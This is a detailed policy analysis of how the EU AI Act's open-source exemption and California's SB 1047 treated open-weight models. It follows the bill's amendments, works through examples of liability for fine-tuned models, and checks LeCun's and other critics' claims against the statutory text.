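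By the usual estimate of training compute, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25, is well over the threshold. Meta released a model of about that size, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. The exemption therefore helps most universities and small companies, but not developers that release frontier models openly.

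Meta's smaller models may not qualify for the exemption either. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence does not count as free and open-source if it restricts companies with very many users, as Llama 2's did. LeCun habitually calls such models open source, but under the guidelines a developer that wants the exemption has to give up more control than Meta did.

### What LeCun, France and Mistral asked for

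LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, but not research or the release of models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar line in a joint paper. They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. Mensch argued that strict rules for products would be enough, because companies responsible for their products would choose suppliers whose models they could trust. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who had also signed the Mozilla statement, discussed the French and German objections that month in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) and noted that he and LeCun both distinguished between the technology and its applications.

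The negotiators who settled the Act in December met some of these requests. They exempted AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market. These exemptions protect work inside a laboratory, but a company that publishes a model's weights is generally putting it on the market, even if it charges nothing. The negotiators kept a code of practice, but only as a way for companies to show they comply with binding duties. They also gave open models a partial exemption. But they rejected the main request. The Act regulates general-purpose models themselves, and its strictest rules apply to the most capable ones, whether or not their weights are open.

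The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, by demanding documents, testing models and fining providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The exemption still stands, and for an open model that keeps it, officials can in practice act over copyright and the summary of training material. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, which include every Llama model up to Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Meta declined to sign the code of practice in July 2025 and must show in other ways that it complies with the same duties.

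The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the order does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. Regulation of open models therefore depends mostly on the duties that apply before release, which are the ones LeCun opposed.

### Access and influence

LeCun had access to the French government. On 19 September 2023, the day he testified in Washington, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on generative AI and made him a member. Mensch and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, also joined. The government described O as a consultant in Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023). Six weeks later, O signed the Mozilla statement under Mistral's name.

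This is weak evidence that LeCun shaped French policy. The committee also included a Google executive, a trade-union official and a copyright scholar, and its proposals were due in March 2024, three months after negotiators had settled the Act. On the day Borne launched the committee, her office already listed sector-specific regulation among the government's aims, so that idea did not come from the committee's work. The government also had its own reasons. In the same announcement it cited sovereignty and investment in French innovation, and Mistral was the obvious French company to protect. Barrot and LeCun both signed the Mozilla statement, but that shows only that they agreed. LeCun may have persuaded ministers in private, and the support of a French scientist with a Turing Award probably made their position more respectable.

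Showing that LeCun had influence would require a draft that changed after he intervened, or a negotiator who credited him with a change. Anyone who credits him with the exemption also has to explain why the negotiators withheld it from the large open models he most wanted to protect.

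## February to August 2024: what SB 1047 required and how its text changed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. His bill put duties on the companies that train the largest models, as the Act's strictest rules did.

The first version was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Legislators amended it ten times between March and August, according to the list of versions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Some amendments changed who would be responsible for what, so a statement about the bill can be accurate for one version but not the next. LeCun made his main attacks in June and July, when the text changed three times.

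### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses in late August. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as reasonably estimated by the developer from average cloud prices when training began. If computing became cheaper, a model could therefore exceed 10^26 operations and stay outside the bill because it cost too little. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to set the threshold for operations. It could not change the $100 million threshold, which would rise only with inflation.

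The duties were about preventing critical harm, which had four forms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
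- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not cover biased hiring software or everyday fraud. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion for available information resembled the marginal-risk test that the NTIA recommended that summer. But a developer could still be responsible for harm that its model "materially enabled". The bill did not define that phrase, so a court would have had to decide how much help from a model was enough.

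### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information or public safety, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

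The bill did not require a state agency to approve the protocol or license the model. Developers had to consider industry practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they could choose the tests themselves. This kept the rules adaptable but would have left developers unsure, at least in the first years, how much testing a court would consider enough.

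Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. The same duties applied to a company that kept its model private and used it in its own business.

Testing would have been harder for companies that publish weights. The protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with changes after training, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, so these companies would have had to estimate what strangers might do to the model. The bill required reasonable care in making that estimate, so a developer did not have to foresee every modification.

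The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike the surrounding duties, this prohibition did not mention reasonable care, so a developer that had tested carefully but misjudged the risk might still have violated it. A court would probably have considered what the developer could have known at the time of release, but the wording did not settle the question.

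A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down every copy and derivative the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights would have had to switch off the copies on its own servers, but not those on other people's machines. Before a shutdown, it would have had to consider whether hospitals, power companies or other critical services depended on the model.

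The bill also set rules for operators of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for, and had to be able to shut those machines down.

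After release, the developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, again with limited redactions. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the first due within 30 days after release. The state would therefore often have received that first statement when an open model's weights were already circulating.

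The protection for whistleblowers was broader than the rest of the bill. Employees could go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to think that the company was breaking the rules, or that any model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers and their contractors could not prevent or punish such reports. Contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers counted as employees. Developers also had to run an anonymous channel for complaints and give whoever used it monthly updates on the investigation.

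### Who could sue, and for what

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for later violations. The harm did not have to be large enough to count as a critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap, and court orders, even if no harm had occurred.

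To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability to customers.

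SB 1047 gave people harmed by a model no new right to sue, but it left their existing rights in place. The state's Civil Code still made people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, a rule the Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the March text.

### How the text changed

The table compares the versions of 7 February, 16 May and 5 June with the one that passed in August.

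| | February | May | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance or general capability | More than 10^26 operations, or enough computing to expect similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | As in June, plus fine-tunes of covered models that take at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Duty of care | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, or take on the full safety duties | As in February | Give reasonable assurance that there is no hazardous capability, or take on the full safety duties | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm |
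| Derivatives | Any copy, however much fine-tuned | As in February | Copies fine-tuned with up to 25 per cent of the original computing | Copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, if this cost more than $10 million; also unmodified copies |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | As in February | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Copies that the developer controls |
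| Perjury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attorney general | Must sue if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone is violating the law | May sue over any violation; penalties do not require harm | As in May | May sue over any violation; penalties require harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, Department of Technology | As in February | As in February | Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models |

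The February text was the most worrying for open-weight developers. A company could avoid most of the duties if it decided, before training, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning an ability to help cause one of the listed harms. It had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that others might make after training. This is very difficult to predict before a model exists. By 16 April the California Legislature had renamed the decision from a "positive safety determination" to a "limited duty exemption", but companies still had to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability.

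The definition of a shutdown was also a problem because it covered all copies of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. Read broadly, this meant a company had to be able to stop copies on strangers' machines, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

On 5 June the California Legislature amended the bill to address both concerns. The new text required developers to give reasonable assurance rather than exclude a possibility, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. It limited the shutdown requirement to copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, and exempted models received under a standard licence that anyone could accept without negotiation, as open-weight models usually are. It also introduced the $100 million cost threshold. News reports correctly dated both the threshold and the shutdown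 limit to June.

Two more rounds of amendments followed within a month. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out a plan to drop the limited duty exemption, create the Board of Frontier Models and require yearly audits from 2028. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model would have to meet the bill's full duties, though these still allowed reasonable levels of risk.

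The text of 3 July, which was current until 19 August, kept the standard of reasonable assurance and the penalty of perjury for false certificates. It replaced the 25 per cent threshold for fine-tuning with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. It also let courts impose penalties for any violation from 2026 onwards, but allowed them to order a model's modification, shutdown or deletion only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The definition of a shutdown now required the developer's control only for derivatives, and not for "a covered model" itself. Because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, downloaded copies were probably still outside the shutdown duty. The August text made this clear by adding the control requirement to both.

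Wiener announced the last large set of changes on 15 August. The bill now required companies to take reasonable care rather than provide reasonable assurance, and an ordinary signed statement replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury. Courts were more familiar with the reasonable care standard. It also shifted attention from whether a model posed an unreasonable risk towards how the company had behaved, although the bill still prohibited risky releases. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its rule-making to the Government Operations Agency. The board now had nine members, including one from the open-source community, and had to approve the agency's regulations.

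In August legislators kept the attorney general's power to sue but changed the conditions for using it. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a penalty before any harm occurred, but could seek an order to change or delete a model only after harm. The August text reversed this, allowing an order before harm and a penalty only afterward. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* wrongly suggested that legislators had removed the threat of legal action by the attorney general. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* more accurately called the change a limit on civil penalties.

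The bill passed every vote comfortably. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 9 to 0 on 2 April, according to the legislative history kept by Plural Policy (2024). The full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May, before amendments added the cost threshold and narrowed the shutdown requirement. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August; FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the members in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, with eight more votes against than in May although the bill had become milder. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

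### A worked example: who answers for a modified model

Suppose a company, the builder, spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A second company, the tuner, fine-tunes the model and publishes the result. An attacker then uses the tuner's version to disable part of a power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

This example assumes that the builder's model is covered under both the June and the August texts, and that the attack meets each text's definition of the harm. The June definition requires that the attack would have been significantly harder to carry out without a covered model that lacked the exemption. The August definition requires that the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it, and that the exclusion for information ordinary people could find elsewhere does not apply.

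If the tuner paid the same price for computing as the builder, each $1 million it spent bought about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

| | Tuner spends $2 million | Tuner spends $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Share of the original computing | 1.3 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Status in June | Derivative | Derivative |
| Status in August | Neither a covered model nor, read literally, a derivative | Derivative |
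| Company with the bill's safety duties | Builder | Builder |

Under the June text, the tuner would have had to use more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, about $37.5 million worth, before its own model stopped being a derivative. At either price, the tuner would therefore have had none of the safety duties. Unless the builder qualified for the limited duty exemption, it would have had to put in place reasonable safeguards against misuse of the model and its derivatives, hold back the model if an unreasonable risk remained, and set reasonable requirements for companies that modified the model.

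To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that the builder broke one of these duties, but not that the breach caused the damage. If the builder relied on the exemption, the attorney general would have to show that its reliance was unreasonable, for example because the builder ignored a danger that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. Courts could impose these penalties only for violations from 2026 onwards. They could also award damages to the people affected.

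Under the August text, a fine-tuned version of a covered model remained a derivative, and the builder's responsibility, unless the tuner spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. TechRepublic mentioned only the cost when it described this exception, but the blogger thezvi pointed out the second condition in *Guide to SB 1047*. At the builder's price, enough computing to meet that condition would cost $22.5 million, so the builder would still be responsible for the $12 million version. The price of computing would have to fall by nearly half before $12 million bought enough operations to make the tuner a developer with duties of its own.

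In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the $2 million version did not count. Read literally, the text made the builder responsible only for copies that were expensive to fine-tune, even though cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. It is unclear whether legislators intended this.

The gap would probably not have protected a careless builder. The builder's protocol had to deal with modifications of the original model, whatever they cost. The bill also counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so the copy that the tuner downloaded was one. The attorney general could therefore argue that the builder materially enabled the attack by releasing the original without proper tests or safeguards. The builder could reply that the tuner's work, rather than the original model, enabled it.

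To win a penalty under this text, the attorney general would have to prove that the builder broke a duty, most likely by failing to take reasonable care, and that the violation caused the damage. The builder would have a good defence if it had tested for the effects of cheap fine-tuning at least as rigorously as its competitors and found no serious risk, but a weak one if it had never tried to remove the model's safeguards before publishing the weights. The penalty for a first violation could not exceed $15 million, which is 2.5 per cent of the damage, so a claim for damages could be a much greater threat.

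Under either text, the power company and its customers could sue the attacker, but to win against the builder or the tuner they would have to prove negligence under ordinary law. The builder could answer that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. A breach of SB 1047 might help the victims, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law aims to prevent. The tuner owes ordinary care in all these cases, even though it has no safety duties under the bill.

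### Would Llama 3.1 have been covered?

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time, on 23 July 2024, while the text of 3 July was current. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 per cent of the bill's computing threshold. A covered model had to pass the thresholds for both computing and cost, so Llama 3.1 was not covered, whatever its training cost. Fine-tuned versions were outside the bill too, because a derivative had to come from a covered model. Meta could have published the weights, and others could have modified them, without any of the duties described above.

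The February and May texts also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. Meta would have found it hard to tell whether Llama 3.1 met this test, because no model in Epoch AI's records had yet passed 10^26 operations and could serve as a comparison. The June text dropped the test.

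## June and July 2024: LeCun's claims about liability, checked against the bill

LeCun attacked SB 1047 in short posts on X while legislators were still rewriting it. *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduced the best known, from 12 July 2024. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), a commentary defending the bill, quoted two others.

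| Date | LeCun's words | Version of the bill then current |
|---|---|---|
| June, day unknown | "Does SB 1047…spell the end of the Californian technology industry?" | 16 May, 5 June or 20 June |
| Undated, probably about 1 July | "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." | Probably 20 June |
| 12 July | The bill "would essentially kill open source AI and significantly slow down or stop AI innovation" | 3 July |

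LeCun based his remark about start-ups on the claim that both they and academic research on large models depend on open-source AI. The prospect, he added, "seems pretty apocalyptic to me". The date is an estimate. *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), an unreliable item on the website Creati.ai, attributed much the same point about Meta and start-ups to him on 1 July.

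All three posts are about the bill's consequences. Other opponents made claims that could be checked against its text. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, people on Twitter were writing that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. That was false, because the bill banned no kind of model. LeCun's "would essentially kill" is a forecast of how companies would react, and it was never tested because Newsom vetoed the bill. But the forecast is only as good as his reasons for it, which depend on what the bill required.

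LeCun did not cite a specific clause of the bill in these posts. On 12 July he recommended an "excellent argument" by Andrew Ng, possibly the one in Ng's *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Ng called the bill an attack on open source and objected that it regulated AI technology instead of its applications. LeCun also held that regulation should target applications. On 15 July, Fortune (2024) listed both men among the bill's critics and reported the opponents' complaint that its language was too vague.

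Investors, trade groups and policy writers made most of the detailed objections. Senator Wiener answered many of them on 1 July in an open letter to two of his most vocal critics, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), did not mention LeCun, but much of it bears on his forecasts.

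### Would developers answer for any misuse?

Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener quoted this claim and denied it. According to Lovely, people at Andreessen Horowitz complained of an "unobtainable requirement" to certify that a model could not cause harm.

Both statements were wrong about the text, which from 5 June asked for reasonable assurance rather than certainty and did not cover everyday fraud.

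The threat of jail came from the certificate of compliance, which the bill required developers to sign under penalty of perjury until the August amendments. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, correctly noted that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. But perjury requires a person to state something they know is false, so a developer who honestly predicted that a model was safe and turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, though some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor might use the threat against a company.

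Some of the confusion was about the limited duty exemption. Chamber of Progress told readers that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm, before testing it, that the model had no hazardous capability and "will not come close to possessing" one. Developers had to affirm this only to claim the exemption. A company that could not do so could still train the model, but had to take on the full safety duties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #69* that he seemed to be one of about five people who understood the exemption, and that everyone else kept mistaking it for a requirement. Legislators dropped the exemption in June, which ended the misunderstanding but also removed a way for developers of large but plainly harmless models to avoid the full safety duties.

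Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, illustrated the fear of liability with a hypothetical case, which Chamber of Progress reprinted. In it, a skilled hacker with poor English wants to break into a wastewater plant's computers. He writes all the malicious code himself and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email from the plant's IT director, which he uses to steal passwords. The request gives the model and its developer no sign of what the email is for, yet Ball thought the company might face an investigation for perjury. He compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

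Under the June text, the developer in the story would have had a good defense. The bill counted a capability as hazardous only if it made the harm significantly easier to cause than it would be without a covered model, and many people and smaller models can write a convincing email. The hacker's secret intention also would not have made the company's certificate a lie. The story is better evidence of how much an investigation could worry a company that had done nothing wrong.

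Ng's objection to this part of the bill was more careful. He thought no builder could ensure that people would never use its model to cause harm on such a scale. The bill did not demand that, but it left developers to guess how much testing would be enough. Brookings defended the bill against most of its critics but conceded that reasonable assurance was less established than reasonable care, which courts have applied for centuries, and that it probably required more of developers. A company could therefore fairly call the standard strict and uncertain in July 2024.

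In his 2023 Senate statement, LeCun had praised the companies' voluntary promise to do testing, and he did not object to testing itself. Wiener argued that his bill turned that promise into law, so that a company could not drop it when its managers changed or competition increased. The two men disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory and what would happen to a company that tested badly.

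### Responsibility for modified models

The critics had a better case about what other people might do with a published model. In a statement that Chamber of Progress quoted, Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that open-source developers would take on "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". He said they would also depend on regulators to decide which harms counted.

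The early versions of the bill did not make clear which models a developer would be responsible for. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, pointed out that these versions counted a modified copy of a model as a derivative but exempted a model trained "entirely independently". He asked which of these described a fine-tuned copy of Llama, since the person fine-tuning it does so independently of Meta. Brookings agreed that this was a real defect. Under the text of 16 May, one company could alter another's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it.

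Legislators fixed this with a numerical limit on fine-tuning, but the limit of 3 July, 3 × 10^25 operations, was very high. The largest LLaMA model of 2023 took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, so

(3 × 10^25) / (5.5 × 10^23) ≈ 55

Even if a stranger had used more than fifty times that model's training compute to modify someone else's covered model, the original developer's duties would still have extended to the result. The limit was about four-fifths of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported in September that, according to Wiener, developers were not responsible once someone had tweaked an open model into what was effectively a different one, but that was true only of enormous tweaks.

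*A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, the coalition that Meta and IBM had launched, described the problem as one of testing. Under the version with the exemption, a model counted as hazardous even if the dangerous ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it to demonstrate that ability. The coalition thought the requirement was nearly impossible to meet because fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything".

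That objection overstates the difficulty. If experts supplied all the dangerous knowledge themselves and could have put it into any small model, the covered model did not make the harm significantly easier to cause. But the objection has merit in intermediate cases, where a capable general model quickly learns a dangerous skill from a modest amount of new data. The developer would then have to estimate how much data that would take, without seeing the data.

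In *AI #71*, Mowshowitz agreed that the bill demanded this and thought it right. He argued that anyone who publishes a model's weights also gives people whatever they can make from them with a reasonable amount of fine-tuning, including a version without safeguards and with its knowledge gaps filled. He would have held closed models to the same rule, because users had found ways around the safeguards of every model so far. He thought any company should therefore test what its model can do without them.

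He was right about the testing, but a company cannot add safeguards after publishing a model's weights, so it has to be surer that the model is safe before release. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. The duties were the same for both, but being unable to add safeguards later would have made them harder for open developers to meet.

How much harder would have depended on the courts. Brookings thought a jury might find that a developer had failed to take reasonable care if it released a model with dangerous abilities and no restrictions, since people could strip the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Learned Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Checking what a model does without its safeguards costs very little beside a loss of $500 million, so a developer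 that skipped the check would look careless. Withholding the model would deprive its users of all its benefits, so if the check showed some danger, but less than certain disaster, a jury could reasonably have decided either way on whether releasing it was careless.

Brookings was applying the August standard, and the July text was probably stricter. But ordinary negligence law already exposed developers to some of the same risk, so a company worried that a jury might call a release careless had reason to hesitate before Wiener introduced his bill. Brookings noted that the bill would have affected open releases only where it required more than that law did.

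It was therefore reasonable to predict that some large releases would stop. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* suggested that the bill could discourage Meta from publishing big models. MLex quoted a critic who thought the bill could slow or stop open releases and perhaps keep some models from being trained at all. Wiener maintained that he supported open source, but he amended the bill because of this concern.

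LeCun's claim that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" was too broad. On 12 July the bill would not have covered any existing open model. Wiener had written on 1 July that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, and even Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published later that month, fell well short. The bill might have ended open release of the largest models, but those were only part of open source AI. Meta was heading towards models of that size, and few other companies would spend more than $100 million on a model to give it away.

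### The shutdown duty

If the bill had required developers to switch off copies on other people's computers, it would have been illegal to release covered models openly, regardless of the bill's rules on care. Y Combinator argued that the "kill switch" and the safety tests together could amount to a ban in practice. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the same complaint about the kill switch in August.

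The February and May texts of SB 1047 gave developers good reason to fear that they would have to shut down copies of their models that other people were running. But anyone who still claimed after 5 June that Meta would have to do this was describing an outdated version of the bill.

Legislators then tried to improve the wording but made it less clear. Brookings traced the ambiguity over "a covered model" to the amendment of 20 June. Downloaded copies were probably still exempt, since the condition that a developer must control a derivative would otherwise have had little point. But the ambiguous wording was in the bill on 12 July and stayed there until August.

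Wiener overstated how clear the bill had been. He wrote on 1 July that he had never intended the duty to apply to models outside a developer's control, that he believed the bill had never required it, and that the recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The February text supports his critics' reading of the first versions, and the August correction suggests that the June amendment was not as clear as he claimed. Brookings also overstated the case when it said that earlier versions had unambiguously required the developer's control. That was true of the 5 June text but not of the two versions before it.

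Wiener's good intentions would not have settled the matter in court, where judges start from the words of a law. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which the research company Answer.AI published on 11 June, left aside whether his aims were good and mainly argued that the bill's actual effect would be very different from what he appeared to intend. Legislators fixed that difference with a few words, at least for the shutdown duty. The objection was sound in spring, weak by July and no longer applied by the end of August, so it is a poor basis for predicting that the bill would kill open models.

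### Start-ups, universities and California's industry

Brookings described the claim that SB 1047 applied directly to start-ups, small businesses and academics as perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. The $100 million threshold had ruled that out since June. Chamber of Progress nevertheless complained that the bill discriminated against start-ups because it was harder on developers of new models than on developers of derivatives, and it said large companies favoured derivatives. The reverse is usually true, since start-ups commonly adapt models built by larger companies, and the bill left the safety duties with those companies.

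Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) raised more specific doubts. Midha and Harris (2024) discussed the bill in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, the firm's podcast of 6 June, after the Senate had passed it almost unopposed. In what appears to be the same episode, a16z asked how a small company was supposed to calculate its costs. It asked whether the company should count earlier training runs or the people it paid to rate the model's answers, and whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model should include what that model had cost to build.

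For most start-ups these questions made no difference. A company that spends $5 million on everything, from failed runs to human ratings, is under $100 million however it counts. Fine-tuning somebody else's expensive base model would not ordinarily have pushed it over either, because the June text treated an ordinary fine-tuned copy as a derivative, for which the base model's developer was responsible.

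In its reply to Wiener, the firm claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings attributed this claim to a misreading of the word "developer". The claim was partly right, because the July limit for fine-tuning did not yet include a cost condition. But reaching that limit would have cost $22.5 million at the price in the worked example above. A small company would not spend that much by accident, although the cost would fall as computing got cheaper. The firm also called the threshold arbitrary and shifting, because a state body could change the number of operations from 2027.

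In his argument about start-ups, LeCun avoided the mistake that Brookings described. He wrote that Meta would be fine and the start-ups would die, so he evidently meant that start-ups would suffer because they depended on models from companies like Meta. The AI Alliance made the same point more soberly, saying that compliance costs might discourage open releases and that smaller companies would lose the models they build on. This would kill start-ups only if large developers stopped publishing, no adequate open model remained, and start-ups could not manage with closed ones.

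The weakest part is the claim that nothing adequate would remain. The open models of 2024 would have stayed available for good, and new ones could have appeared below the threshold. In the first week of July, Mowshowitz reported that Google's new Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, had become the highest-rated open model on the Arena, a ranking based on users' comparisons of answers, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. By the usual estimate, a model of Gemma's size reaches 10^26 operations only after training on

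10^26 / (6 × 2.7 × 10^10) ≈ 6.2 × 10^14 tokens

That is 620 trillion tokens, about forty times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The best open model by that measure was therefore far outside the bill's scope when LeCun was predicting the end of open-source AI.

Start-ups could also pay for access to a closed model through an API, as many did. They would have lost some independence, because the supplier could raise prices or change the model, and some could not have sent customers' confidential data to another company. A company whose whole product depended on running its own model might have failed, but LeCun offered no evidence that start-ups in general would.

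The threat to universities was slower and more specific. If developers had stopped publishing the weights of models above the bill's threshold, academics would have fallen further behind the companies each year, because few universities could train such models themselves. Researchers could still have studied smaller models and those already public, but some work requires the weights of the most capable models, such as research into how abilities emerge as models grow or how easily someone can remove the newest models' safeguards. Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 suggests that this could have begun to matter within two or three years of the bill's passage.

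Critics on both sides tended to leave out the awkward choice of who should answer for later modifications to a model. Holding the original developer responsible makes open release riskier, as Askonas and the AI Alliance feared, while holding the company that modifies the model responsible puts the burden on the start-ups that LeCun wanted to protect. Legislators mostly chose the original developer, which had more money and knew more about the model. LeCun's preferred law would have put the duty on whoever sold a finished product, including many of the start-ups, but only for products in regulated uses and without the requirement to guard against catastrophes.

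His June question about the end of California's technology industry depended partly on companies leaving. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that most start-ups would have to move to friendlier states or countries, and that open-source research in the United States would be "completely crushed". Moving would not have helped a covered developer much because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, as the state's privacy law does. To escape the bill, a company would have had to stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. It might still have hired and invested elsewhere out of irritation or fear of later laws, but almost any regulation could prompt that. Wiener also recalled predictions that San Francisco would lose its technology companies to Miami and Austin, and said that the city had since recovered.

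### Was the liability new?

Andreessen Horowitz told founders that SB 1047 would create new civil liability. Wiener called this misleading, because people can already sue any developer, large or small, whose model contributes to their injuries. He described the liability under his bill as "profoundly smaller and more narrow". He wrote that only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs".

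Wiener described existing law correctly but misdescribed his own bill. Both the June text and the text of 3 July, two days after his letter, would have let the state collect penalties from a company with an inadequate safety protocol even if its model had never hurt anyone. Negligence law has no equivalent to such a penalty.

The bill's supporters knew that its earlier text let the attorney general sue over careless practices before any harm occurred. Brookings described this power and regretted its loss, though it slightly overstated the change, since the August version still let the attorney general ask for a court order before harm. Anthropic had asked legislators to drop what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement". Lovely reported in mid-August that Wiener was reluctant to do so fully, which implies that he too thought the bill contained this power.

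On this point, the critics described the bill more accurately than Wiener, its author, did. His error matters because he was accusing his opponents of distorting the bill, and because it concerned the question that would most worry a company's lawyers. The error does not support the claim that start-ups would face the new liability, since only developers of covered models could break the bill's duties.

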